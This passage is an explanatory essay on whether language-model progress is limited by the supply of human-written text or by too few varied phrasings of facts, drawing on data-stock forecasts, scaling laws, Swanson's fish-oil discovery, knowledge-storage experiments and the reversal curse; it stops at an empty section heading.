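# Whether AI progress is limited by the stock of human-written knowledge or by a shortage of varied phrasings

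## What separates knowledge from text

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. They learn mostly from writing that people have published, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. For years, developers improved the models partly by training them on more of this writing. The largest training sets are now approaching the size of the usable public supply, and researchers disagree about how this will affect further progress.

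One view holds that the supply of human-written text, and the knowledge in it, limits further progress. Another holds that models have absorbed only part of what the text contains, because most facts are phrased in too few ways for a model to learn them well. A third holds that the argument about text is secondary, since extending knowledge requires acting in the world and observing the results.

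The answer matters because it determines what would help. A developer with enough computing power can fix a shortage of phrasings by having a model restate existing documents and then training on the restatements. That will not fix a shortage of knowledge, because somebody has to find out something new, which can happen only as fast as laboratory and field work allow. Both shortages could exist at once, for different sorts of facts.

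### Tokens and pretraining

A language model takes in text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put one token at around 0.8 English words, so a 400-word article comes to about 500 tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model runs through an enormous collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, training pushes down this sum:

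loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ given x₁) + … + log p(xₙ given x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token, given the tokens before it.

A model learns facts because they help with prediction, though the formula has no separate term for them. After the words "gallium melts at", a model that has learned the melting point puts most of the probability on the right digits, while one that hasn't spreads it over many. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so in a collection of ten trillion tokens, training pushes much harder towards a fact that helps predict a million of them than towards one that helps predict three, even if the rarer fact is more important.

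### Counting words and counting facts

Knowledge here means the information a text gives about the world, as distinct from its wording. The two can grow separately. Suppose a model rewrites a 400-word biography of a Victorian botanist a thousand times in different words, producing about half a million tokens. Every version gives the same birthplace, career and date of death, so a person who read all thousand would know no more about the botanist than after reading the first. Now suppose a chemist adds one line to a table of measurements, giving the name of a new compound and its melting point, 114 °C. The line takes perhaps ten tokens, but it contains information that no earlier text did.

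Unlike a person, a model may well need many of those versions before it can answer a question about the botanist. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment. But even if the versions help a model learn the facts in the biography, they don't add any new ones.

Tokens are also much easier to count than facts. "She was born in Leeds in 1851" could count as one fact, or two, or three if we include the implied fact that she was born in England. There is no agreed unit, which is probably one reason why estimates of the supply are in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues do correct their count for low-quality text. Their working definition of quality, which they admit is fairly vague, is that one dataset is better than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. This measures how useful the text is to a model, not how many different facts it contains.

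Public discussion often treats knowledge and text as the same thing. In January 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said in an interview that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was talking about the supply of human-written data, and if he was right, developers had used most of the text worth collecting. Human knowledge would be exhausted only if models had also learned everything in that text and the text contained everything that people know.

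### Four kinds of facts

It helps to sort facts by how a body of text holds them.

- Common facts are those that many texts state. That Paris is the capital of France is one.
- Rare facts are those that a single text states, or a handful. The melting point in the chemist's table is a rare fact.
- Implied facts follow from what texts say, though no text states them. If an obituary gives the botanist's year of birth as 1851, and a parish history says that the local vicar was born in 1849, then the vicar was the older of the two. Quite possibly nobody has ever written that down.
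- Absent facts are those that no text states or implies, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

Rarity is a matter of degree. At the extreme, a fact can be recorded even though nobody knows it. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, observed that a discovery made a century ago may still be part of what is known about the world even if no living person has looked at the records of it.

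Whether a fact is missing also depends on which collection of text is meant. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points to company archives, niche scientific fields and private datastores, whose contents appear rarely or never in pretraining text. A fact that appears throughout a hospital's files can be absent from a model's training text. It is hard to tell from a wrong answer whether the training text lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, treats these as different faults, and the model's developers distinguish them by comparing its answers with and without a search tool.

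### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example of an implied fact comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. He reached this idea by reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other, without treating patients or running experiments.

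*EpiphaNet*, which describes a later software tool for making such discoveries, sets out the steps. A search for papers on Raynaud's found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that did not deform as easily as they should. This suggested looking at research on blood in general. Some of that research, in papers whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil in the diet lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. Together, the findings suggest that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's because it changes the blood in the direction opposite to the change found in patients, but neither set of papers said this.

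Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge" and described the two sets of papers as "complementary but disjoint", a phrase quoted in Bekhuis's (2006) review of his work, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. He linked magnesium to migraine by the same method. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists five forms that such knowledge can take: a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more published premises, an overlooked refutation of a hypothesis, a set of weak independent tests that add up to strong evidence, the solution to a problem in the form of a solution to a similar one, and a correlation that nobody has noticed.

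A conclusion can be hard to find even when the literature implies it. The general pattern is that A affects B, B affects C, and so perhaps A affects C. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two colleagues, who do this kind of research, call the number of such chains in the scientific literature astronomical in a piece for the OECD. As a rough calculation, if a field has 100,000 concepts and papers link each of them to 100 others, there are 100,000 × 100 × 100, or a billion, two-step chains, and most of them don't suggest anything interesting.

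*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked everything connected to Raynaud's through intermediate terms. Fish oil, which Swanson had linked to Raynaud's, came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections and 1,512th when it used a statistical measure of association. Magnesium did better on the migraine list, at 166th and 458th. Both scoring rules were simple, and a better one might have placed both links higher. The same paper also says that Swanson did not use the open-ended method in these cases, meaning he did not start from the disease alone with no idea of what it might connect to. This is hard to reconcile with the step-by-step account in *EpiphaNet*. The difference matters because checking a connection one already suspects is much less work than picking it out of a thousand candidates.

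Knowing when the vicar and the botanist were born settles who was older, but knowing that A affects B and B affects C does not settle whether A affects C. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks. The two sets of papers therefore implied only a good hypothesis. Bekhuis writes that independent experiments, such as clinical trials, still have to test the hypotheses this method produces. Smalheiser and colleagues add that, other things being equal, the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true. They count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by a few research groups, and experiments have confirmed some of them.

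### What the trial added

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or twelve olive-oil capsules as a placebo. The researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the patients' fingers, in room air and in water baths from 40 °C down to 10 °C, and timed how long an attack took to begin. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

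Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Among patients with the primary form who had an attack in the test at the start of the trial, five of the eleven who took fish oil had a later visit, at six or twelve weeks, when the researchers could no longer induce one, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The evidence is modest because the groups were small and the statistical margins thin (p = 0.05 for this comparison). Still, the chain from blood viscosity to fish oil does not distinguish the two forms or give a figure of 46.5 minutes. These were absent facts before the trial, and the researchers learned them by testing patients with their fingers in cold water.

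Davies makes much the same distinction. People can infer some new knowledge from what they already know, but often part of the necessary information is missing, and somebody has to gather it by experiment or survey. The distinction can be blurry. Theory may give a fair estimate of the melting point of a compound that no chemist has made, and the better the theory, the more of the answer the existing literature already implies. To learn the rest, somebody has to make the compound and heat it.

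### Skill that nobody writes down

People have some knowledge that is missing from text. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and a baker can feel when the dough is ready. People have written a lot about both activities, but reading all of it would not teach someone to ride a bicycle.

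Tacit knowledge doesn't need to be discovered, as an absent fact does, because someone already has it, but it is hard to get out of that person. It also differs from knowledge that people could write down but never do, such as how to start a particular old boiler, which the caretaker could explain in two sentences. Wilson had this wider category in mind when he wrote that the public stock of knowledge is smaller than the sum of what individuals know, because much of what they know will never become public.

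### Which facts each view is about

The most careful proponents of the view that the supply of text sets the limit measure that supply in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human-written text cannot sustain the growth of language models beyond this decade, with training sets reaching the size of the whole stock, some hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Applied to facts, the claim covers both common and rare ones, because once a training set includes nearly everything that people have published, there are few facts of either kind left to add.

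Those who blame a shortage of phrasings are mostly concerned with rare facts, which the training text contains but the model has not learned. *Continually self-improving AI* cites a requirement of thousands of examples per fact, which a fact that appears in only one table cannot meet. DatologyAI, which works on training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer, claims in *Eating the Rainbow* that rephrasing real documents gets models past the "data wall", the point at which fresh text of useful quality runs out. The view extends fairly naturally to implied facts. Swanson formed his fish oil hypothesis by reading existing papers, and a model could likewise write out a conclusion that no document states and then train on it.

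The third view, that a learner has to act and observe, applies to absent facts and tacit skill. It also applies to implied facts when, as with fish oil, the literature yields a hypothesis that only a trial can test. In a short blog post, *The LLM Training Corpus is a Small Subset of All Knowledge*, Skycak bluntly argues that most knowledge has never been written down in public and that the way to reach it is to solve messy problems in the real world. He gives no figure for "most", and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there is no agreed way to count facts.

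## The case that human writing is running out

The worry about text starts from a regularity in how language models improve. They predict better as they get bigger and as they train on more text, and they need both. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a formula to this pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A, B, α and β are constants. If D stops growing, a developer can still shrink the middle term by building a bigger model, but the last term stays the same and the gains level off. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, quotes Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the 2024 estimate by Villalobos and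 colleagues, as saying that once you hit this limit, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

### Counting the web

Because nobody has a complete copy of the web to measure, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the part that search engines index, using Google's index as a stand-in. They chose 100 words, found the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one in a thousand sampled pages and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was also the median estimate across the 100 words, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's result counts are unreliable, however. The counts it supplies to programmers, which the researchers used, are about twice as high as those on its ordinary search page.

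The average web page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, based on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets come. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a page has about 1,750 tokens and 250 billion pages have roughly 440 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation to account for the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also made a separate estimate of 3,100 trillion from the number of internet users and the amount each one uploads. They treat this as an upper bound because it includes text that search engines can't reach.

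Much of this text is not worth training on. The paper cites an experiment in which a model did best when trained on only a tenth of the raw web text, and it estimates that between 10% and 40% is usable. It then adjusts the total upwards, because a model can still learn from text it has already gone through. It caps this gain at five times.

Epoch AI, the research institute that produced the estimate, puts it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure is easy to misread as the amount of distinct text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, only about 100 trillion are distinct, and the rest of the 300 trillion are repeats.

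### When demand catches up

To estimate demand for text, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so four more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion (10 × 2.4⁴) in 2028. They expect the stock of human-written text to grow by at most 10% a year, which makes little difference.

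Their second projection starts from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is C = 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that, for a fixed amount of computing, a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch expected in 2028, would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens. Such a run would use roughly a thousand times the estimated computing behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so even on this view there was a lot of room left to scale up. Combining the two projections gives a median year of 2028 for training sets to match the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

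The date of full use is not very sensitive to the estimate of supply. Demand more than doubles each year, so if Google's index were half the estimated size, full use would come only nine or ten months sooner.

Developers can also bring the date forward by overtraining, which means training a model on more text than is optimal for its size. For the same training cost, they get a smaller model trained on more text. It performs a little worse than the best model they could have trained, but it is cheaper to run. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. That is over 200 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the optimal ratio.

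For a fixed amount of computing, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of k shrinks the model by a factor of √k and raises the amount of text needed by the same factor. Overtraining by 5 times takes about 2.2 times as much text, which is nearly a year's growth in demand, so the date moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by 100 times takes ten times as much text, or over two and a half years' growth, and moves the date to 2025. Using a simple model of revenues and costs, Epoch AI found that overtraining by as much as 100 times could be profitable. But Villalobos and colleagues point out that developers normally do this only with smaller models, such as the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The 2025 date assumes that they would do it with their largest models too.

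In 2022, Epoch wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It had estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could do better than those trained on curated text, and that training on the same text several times did little harm. The estimate of supply grew about thirtyfold in two years, hardly any of it because people had written more. The stock depends on what text developers know how to use, so Epoch's 2024 estimate could also change substantially.

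### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wide audience at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted. On a slide, he called the internet "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicted the end of pretraining as developers knew it, because computing power was growing and data was not. But he added that the existing data could still take AI further.

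Sutskever was talking about data. The Decoder's coverage noted that people can copy files but not oil, and suggested that his concern was probably the knowledge and insights in the data, which nobody can duplicate endlessly. That may have been his concern, but he doesn't say so in the quoted remarks. The comparison with oil is also loose, because burning oil uses it up, while a document is still there after training, and a model that learned little from it the first time can train on it again.

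A month later, in his January 2025 interview, Musk himself treated running out of data as running out of knowledge. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025) quotes his remarks at greater length. He first said that the industry had run out of "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos", then immediately described this as the sum of human knowledge. TRT World's headline, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, included only the second claim.

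Even the first is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) puts Llama 3's training set at 15.6 trillion tokens, one of the largest disclosed in 2024. If 10% to 40% of the indexed web is usable, Llama 3 was trained on between 8% and 31% of the usable distinct text. Developers who keep their figures secret may have used more, and Musk may have been thinking only of the best material.

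### What has happened since

The range of dates in the 2024 forecast began this year, but it is hard to say how close developers are to the limit, because those with the strongest models mostly don't publish the size of their training sets. If training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year, the largest would now be around 58 trillion tokens. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts them between tens and hundreds of trillions, without giving a source. Epoch AI reports on an undated page that language datasets are growing 3.7 times a year, and at that rate they would match the stock more than a year before 2028.

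Text has also become harder to get. Nature reported in December 2024 on an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that studies AI training data. In the best and most heavily used web content in three major datasets, the share of tokens that websites closed to crawlers (programs that collect pages) rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Epoch's estimate includes text whether or not its owners allow its use. Losing a third of the supply would bring forward the date when text runs out by only about half a year, but this understates the damage because the closures affected the best text. But the closures restrict only developers who respect them, and they don't delete existing copies.

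None of this has visibly slowed AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results on many tests into one score. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. Its figures to the start of September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4.

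All of this is consistent with a text limit. The forecast's median date for running out of text was 2028, so it implied that there would still be unused text in 2026. Progress could also continue after the text ran out. Epoch AI used Hoffmann's formula, with the training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens, to calculate that developers could gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing by enlarging their models before the benefit levelled off. Better algorithms would help as well. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

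The index also doesn't show what, if anything, has replaced found text, because it measures how models perform, not what went into them. Patel thinks the gains have come mainly from more and better data. Companies pay experts to write sample work and marking guides, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. The models also attempt tasks many times and train on the attempts that pass a check. He argues that if secret techniques were responsible, openly available models would trail the best closed ones by more than the current four months or so. Data is easier to copy, because a rival can get it by querying a competitor's model. The short gap is some evidence for his view, though techniques also spread when engineers change jobs.

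If Patel is right, models still depend on human writing, but some of it is now commissioned from experts. Villalobos and colleagues had considered paying people to write and rejected it as a way to increase the supply of text. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The experts produce far less than that, but they write about things the models do badly.

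### Private text, pictures and video

The indexed web is a small part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Adding all of it would delay the point when developers have used all the available text by only a year and a half. Villalobos told Nature that even a tenfold increase in the stock "only buys you around three years of scaling". Developers are also unlikely to get all the text from these platforms and apps, because using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy and rival companies each hold a part.

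This answer is good on volume but weaker on knowledge. A billion messages saying that someone is running late contain very little that a model could use. A chemical company's laboratory notebooks might amount to a tiny fraction of that text, and so add almost nothing to a token count, but record thousands of measurements that appear nowhere else.

Pictures and video are hard to measure in tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assume about 30 tokens for an image or a second of video. They estimate the stock at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, and conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage. Nature describes a talk in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a four-year-old has absorbed 50 times as much data by looking at objects as a language model gets from 10¹³ tokens. At 30 tokens a second, four years of looking for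 twelve hours a day comes to about 2 billion tokens. LeCun's figure is equivalent to 500 trillion, more than 200,000 times as much.

No conversion rate can determine how much an hour of video improves a model, which is what matters. But Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on text improved a model's performance on other media, and vice versa. Villalobos was less hopeful that specialised scientific data, such as genomes, would help train language models.

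### People learn from far less text

People learn from a tiny fraction of the language that models need. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so a model trained on 10 trillion has seen 50,000 times as much. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* gives a smaller ratio, about 1,000, comparing a training set of a trillion words with what a 13-year-old has encountered. Both ratios suggest that the shortage comes from the way models learn. If people can do so much with so little text, there must be a more efficient method, and developers could copy it.

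The blogger dynomight doubts that copying human learning will be easy, because people don't start from nothing at birth. In dynomight's view, a child's short life comes after billions of years of evolution, which worked on what amounts to an enormous quantity of data.

Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have given people anything like a trained model. At most it found a good way to learn. But a reader of dynomight's essay had already pointed out that a learning method may take very little space to write down and still take vast amounts of data and computing to find. The genome's small size therefore doesn't show how hard the method was to discover. In reply, dynomight largely agreed, but wondered whether evolution had really selected that strongly for intelligence. If it hadn't, the method might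 not be so complicated.

Even counting sensory data, which Patel estimates at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens per person, a large gap remains. Patel also notes that people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Dynomight mentions KS, who has apparently had no sense of touch or body position since birth and is still reasonably intelligent, but admits that this is one person in one paper. Single skills are harder to compare. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of a self-driving car's training data, because the teenager also has years of other experience. Patel counts those years too and still finds that the cars need at least a thousand times as much data.

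Size doesn't explain why models need so much more text than people either. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model, and Hoffmann's formula implies that bigger models need less text. But the saving is limited. At the optimal balance of size and text, the middle term equals β/α times the last one. An infinitely large model would lose the middle term, so it could reach the same loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less text. With the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, while the gap with people is at least in the thousands. If the formula holds that far, enlarging today's models will not close the gap.

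The remaining option is to find a different learning method. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could find one themselves once they are good enough at AI research, and would then need no more examples to learn a job than a person does. This assumes that they can search much more efficiently than evolution did, which nobody has shown yet. If this worked, AI systems could learn much more from the existing text, just as a person can often learn a fact by reading it once.

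## The case that facts need many phrasings

Today's models need far more than one reading to learn a fact. A model can recite a sentence word for word from memory and still fail to answer a simple question about it. If this happens often, much of the knowledge in existing text is unavailable to people who ask models questions, and developers could recover some of it without finding new text.

This is hard to study in a model trained on the web. When such a model answers that Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, it may have learned this from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using facts about invented people.

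### A hundred thousand invented people

They made up 100,000 people and gave each one a name, date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They picked all of these at random except the city of work, which was wherever the employer had its headquarters. A program then turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

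Next they trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, using 124 million parameters and a design based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They then fine-tuned it, a shorter stage of training on examples of a particular task, in this case answering questions about half of the people. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them, so it could answer only by extracting the facts from the biographies.

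When each person had a single biography, the model trained on the set 540 times. Afterward, it could predict the first token of each detail in a biography with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same.

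| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording, so "phrasing" is a slightly misleading name for what the model lacked.

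### Where the model keeps a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the model using a technique called probing. As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token and uses them to predict the next token. Researchers can train a simple formula to guess something from those numbers, such as the person's employer. If the formula guesses well at some point in the text, the information is available to the model there.

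With one biography per person, the formula guessed the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding details rather than to the person, learning something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question gives only the person's name, so the model lacked the details it needed to recall the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the formula guessed nearly every detail correctly as soon as the name had appeared.

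This makes sense because, when the sentences come in a fixed order, the same details always come before the employer, and together they identify the person as well as the name does. Training then doesn't particularly favor linking the employer to the name. If the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer.

But two results show that a model doesn't need every fact in many forms. First, when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography per person. Second, they added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach details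 to names, and then did so for everyone else.

The extra text had to resemble the biographies, because adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The web is full of varied writing about famous people, so a model may learn an obscure politician's birthplace from very few mentions. It would probably need more mentions to learn a melting point from an unusual table, because fewer well-known facts appear in that form.

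### How much a model can store

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store. They counted it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each of their invented people has one of about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of details, so knowing the right combination is worth the base-2 logarithm of that number, or about 47.6 bits.

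When training exposed a model to each fact 1,000 times, the model stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. The facts about 100,000 people, including their names, take up about 5.8 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters has room for about twenty times that, so a lack of space did not cause the first experiment's failures.

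Varied phrasing has little effect on how much a model memorises, but a large effect on whether it can use what it memorised. A model trained on the same biography 1,000 times stored almost as much as one trained on 1,000 different versions, but unlike the second model, it could answer almost no questions about what it had stored.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The estimate is rough, but the leading models are far larger, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be what stops them from learning what people have written.

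These figures come from text that contained only useful facts. When seven out of every eight tokens were junk, the useful knowledge a model stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Rare facts on the web are especially vulnerable to this loss because they have few exposures and a lot of junk around them. Simply putting the same marker in front of every useful passage, much as one might add the name of a reliable website, reduced the factor of 20 to 2.

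### The reversal curse

Order also matters within a sentence. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They made up 30 facts in the form "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", reworded each one 30 times, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given a description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

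All 30 versions of a fact put the description first, so rewording didn't help with the reverse question. When the researchers trained on facts with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, more facts, and extra examples that stated other facts in both orders didn't help either. But a model such as GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A if the prompt contains "A is B", so the problem is in what the model learns from training, not in its ability to do the logic.

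The training loss may explain why. Training on a sentence that starts with the composer's name and ends with the title raises the probability of the title given the name. The loss has no term for the probability of the name given the title unless another sentence puts them in that order.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. This is probably because many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few are about her. This is less certain than the result with invented facts, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training text.

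Other training methods can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, while Llama, which predicts the next token, scored 0%. But filling in blanks has its own weaknesses. When Allen-Zhu and Li tried it on their biographies, the model learned to link the city of Bellevue with the state of Washington, which appeared next to it in the sentence, instead of linking either to the person. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction and trained on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names intact. The model did far better on reversal questions without any new text.

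Golovneva and colleagues argue that training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem, because a few facts appear extremely often and most appear rarely. But all these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still have it. Today's models might do better because their training text states more facts in both orders, or because they can write out their reasoning before answering. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could run through actors whose mothers it knows, and so sometimes answer correctly without having learned the fact in that order.

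Models trained this year do show a closely related weakness. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to the training text of models learning two languages. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer questions in the other, relative to an exposure in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, the figure was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion.

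To rule out differences in grammar and culture, they then used two copies of English that were identical except that each word had a different token number in each copy. There was no benefit. The model seems to need to be trained on a fact in the same tokens it will later use. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li got a better result with French, raising accuracy to about 40% by adding translations of their biographies. French and English share an alphabet, and an American's name and employer look much the same in both.

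### Writing out the connections

If models need to meet facts in several arrangements, developers can produce the arrangements. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, meaning the people, places, concepts and so on that matter in it.
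2. For every pair and every group of three entities on the list, the language model reads the document again and writes a passage about how they are related in it.
3. A second model trains on all these passages, together with some general text to stop it forgetting what it already knows.

The second step varies the text without relying on the language model to rephrase the same thing in new ways. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each pair or group requires a different passage.

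GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens in this way, or 350 for every token in the originals. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without letting it consult them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Each doubling of the generated text added about the same number of points. GPT-4 itself scored 51.3% without the documents, so the smaller model must have learned from their contents and not just from what GPT-4 already knew.

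Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on plain paraphrases did better, but the gains levelled off sooner than EntiGraph's. The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, about 29 versions of each document, so they have no comparison at the full 455 million. An EntiGraph passage about two entities may also spell out a connection that the document only implies, which a faithful paraphrase would not do. Some of EntiGraph's lead may therefore come from stating these implied facts rather than from more varied phrasing.

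Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, also found that paraphrases alone helped little. They took 128 Japanese news articles that a model had not seen and trained it on 200 paraphrases of each. Accuracy on a sample of 100 questions rose from 2% to 14%. The best result, 82%, came only after repeated rounds that also trained the model on questions and answers and taught it to prefer correct answers over its own.

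An ordinary search tool still beats EntiGraph. The Llama model without EntiGraph training scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the documents. Training alone produced about 80% of the improvement that search did, and combining the two raised the score to 62.6%. So for a small company archive, it may be simpler to let a model search the files.

Yang and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the claim that models need thousands of examples per fact. But the storage experiments show only that it takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill a model to capacity, and that a model stores half as much after 100.

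### Rewording and re-explaining

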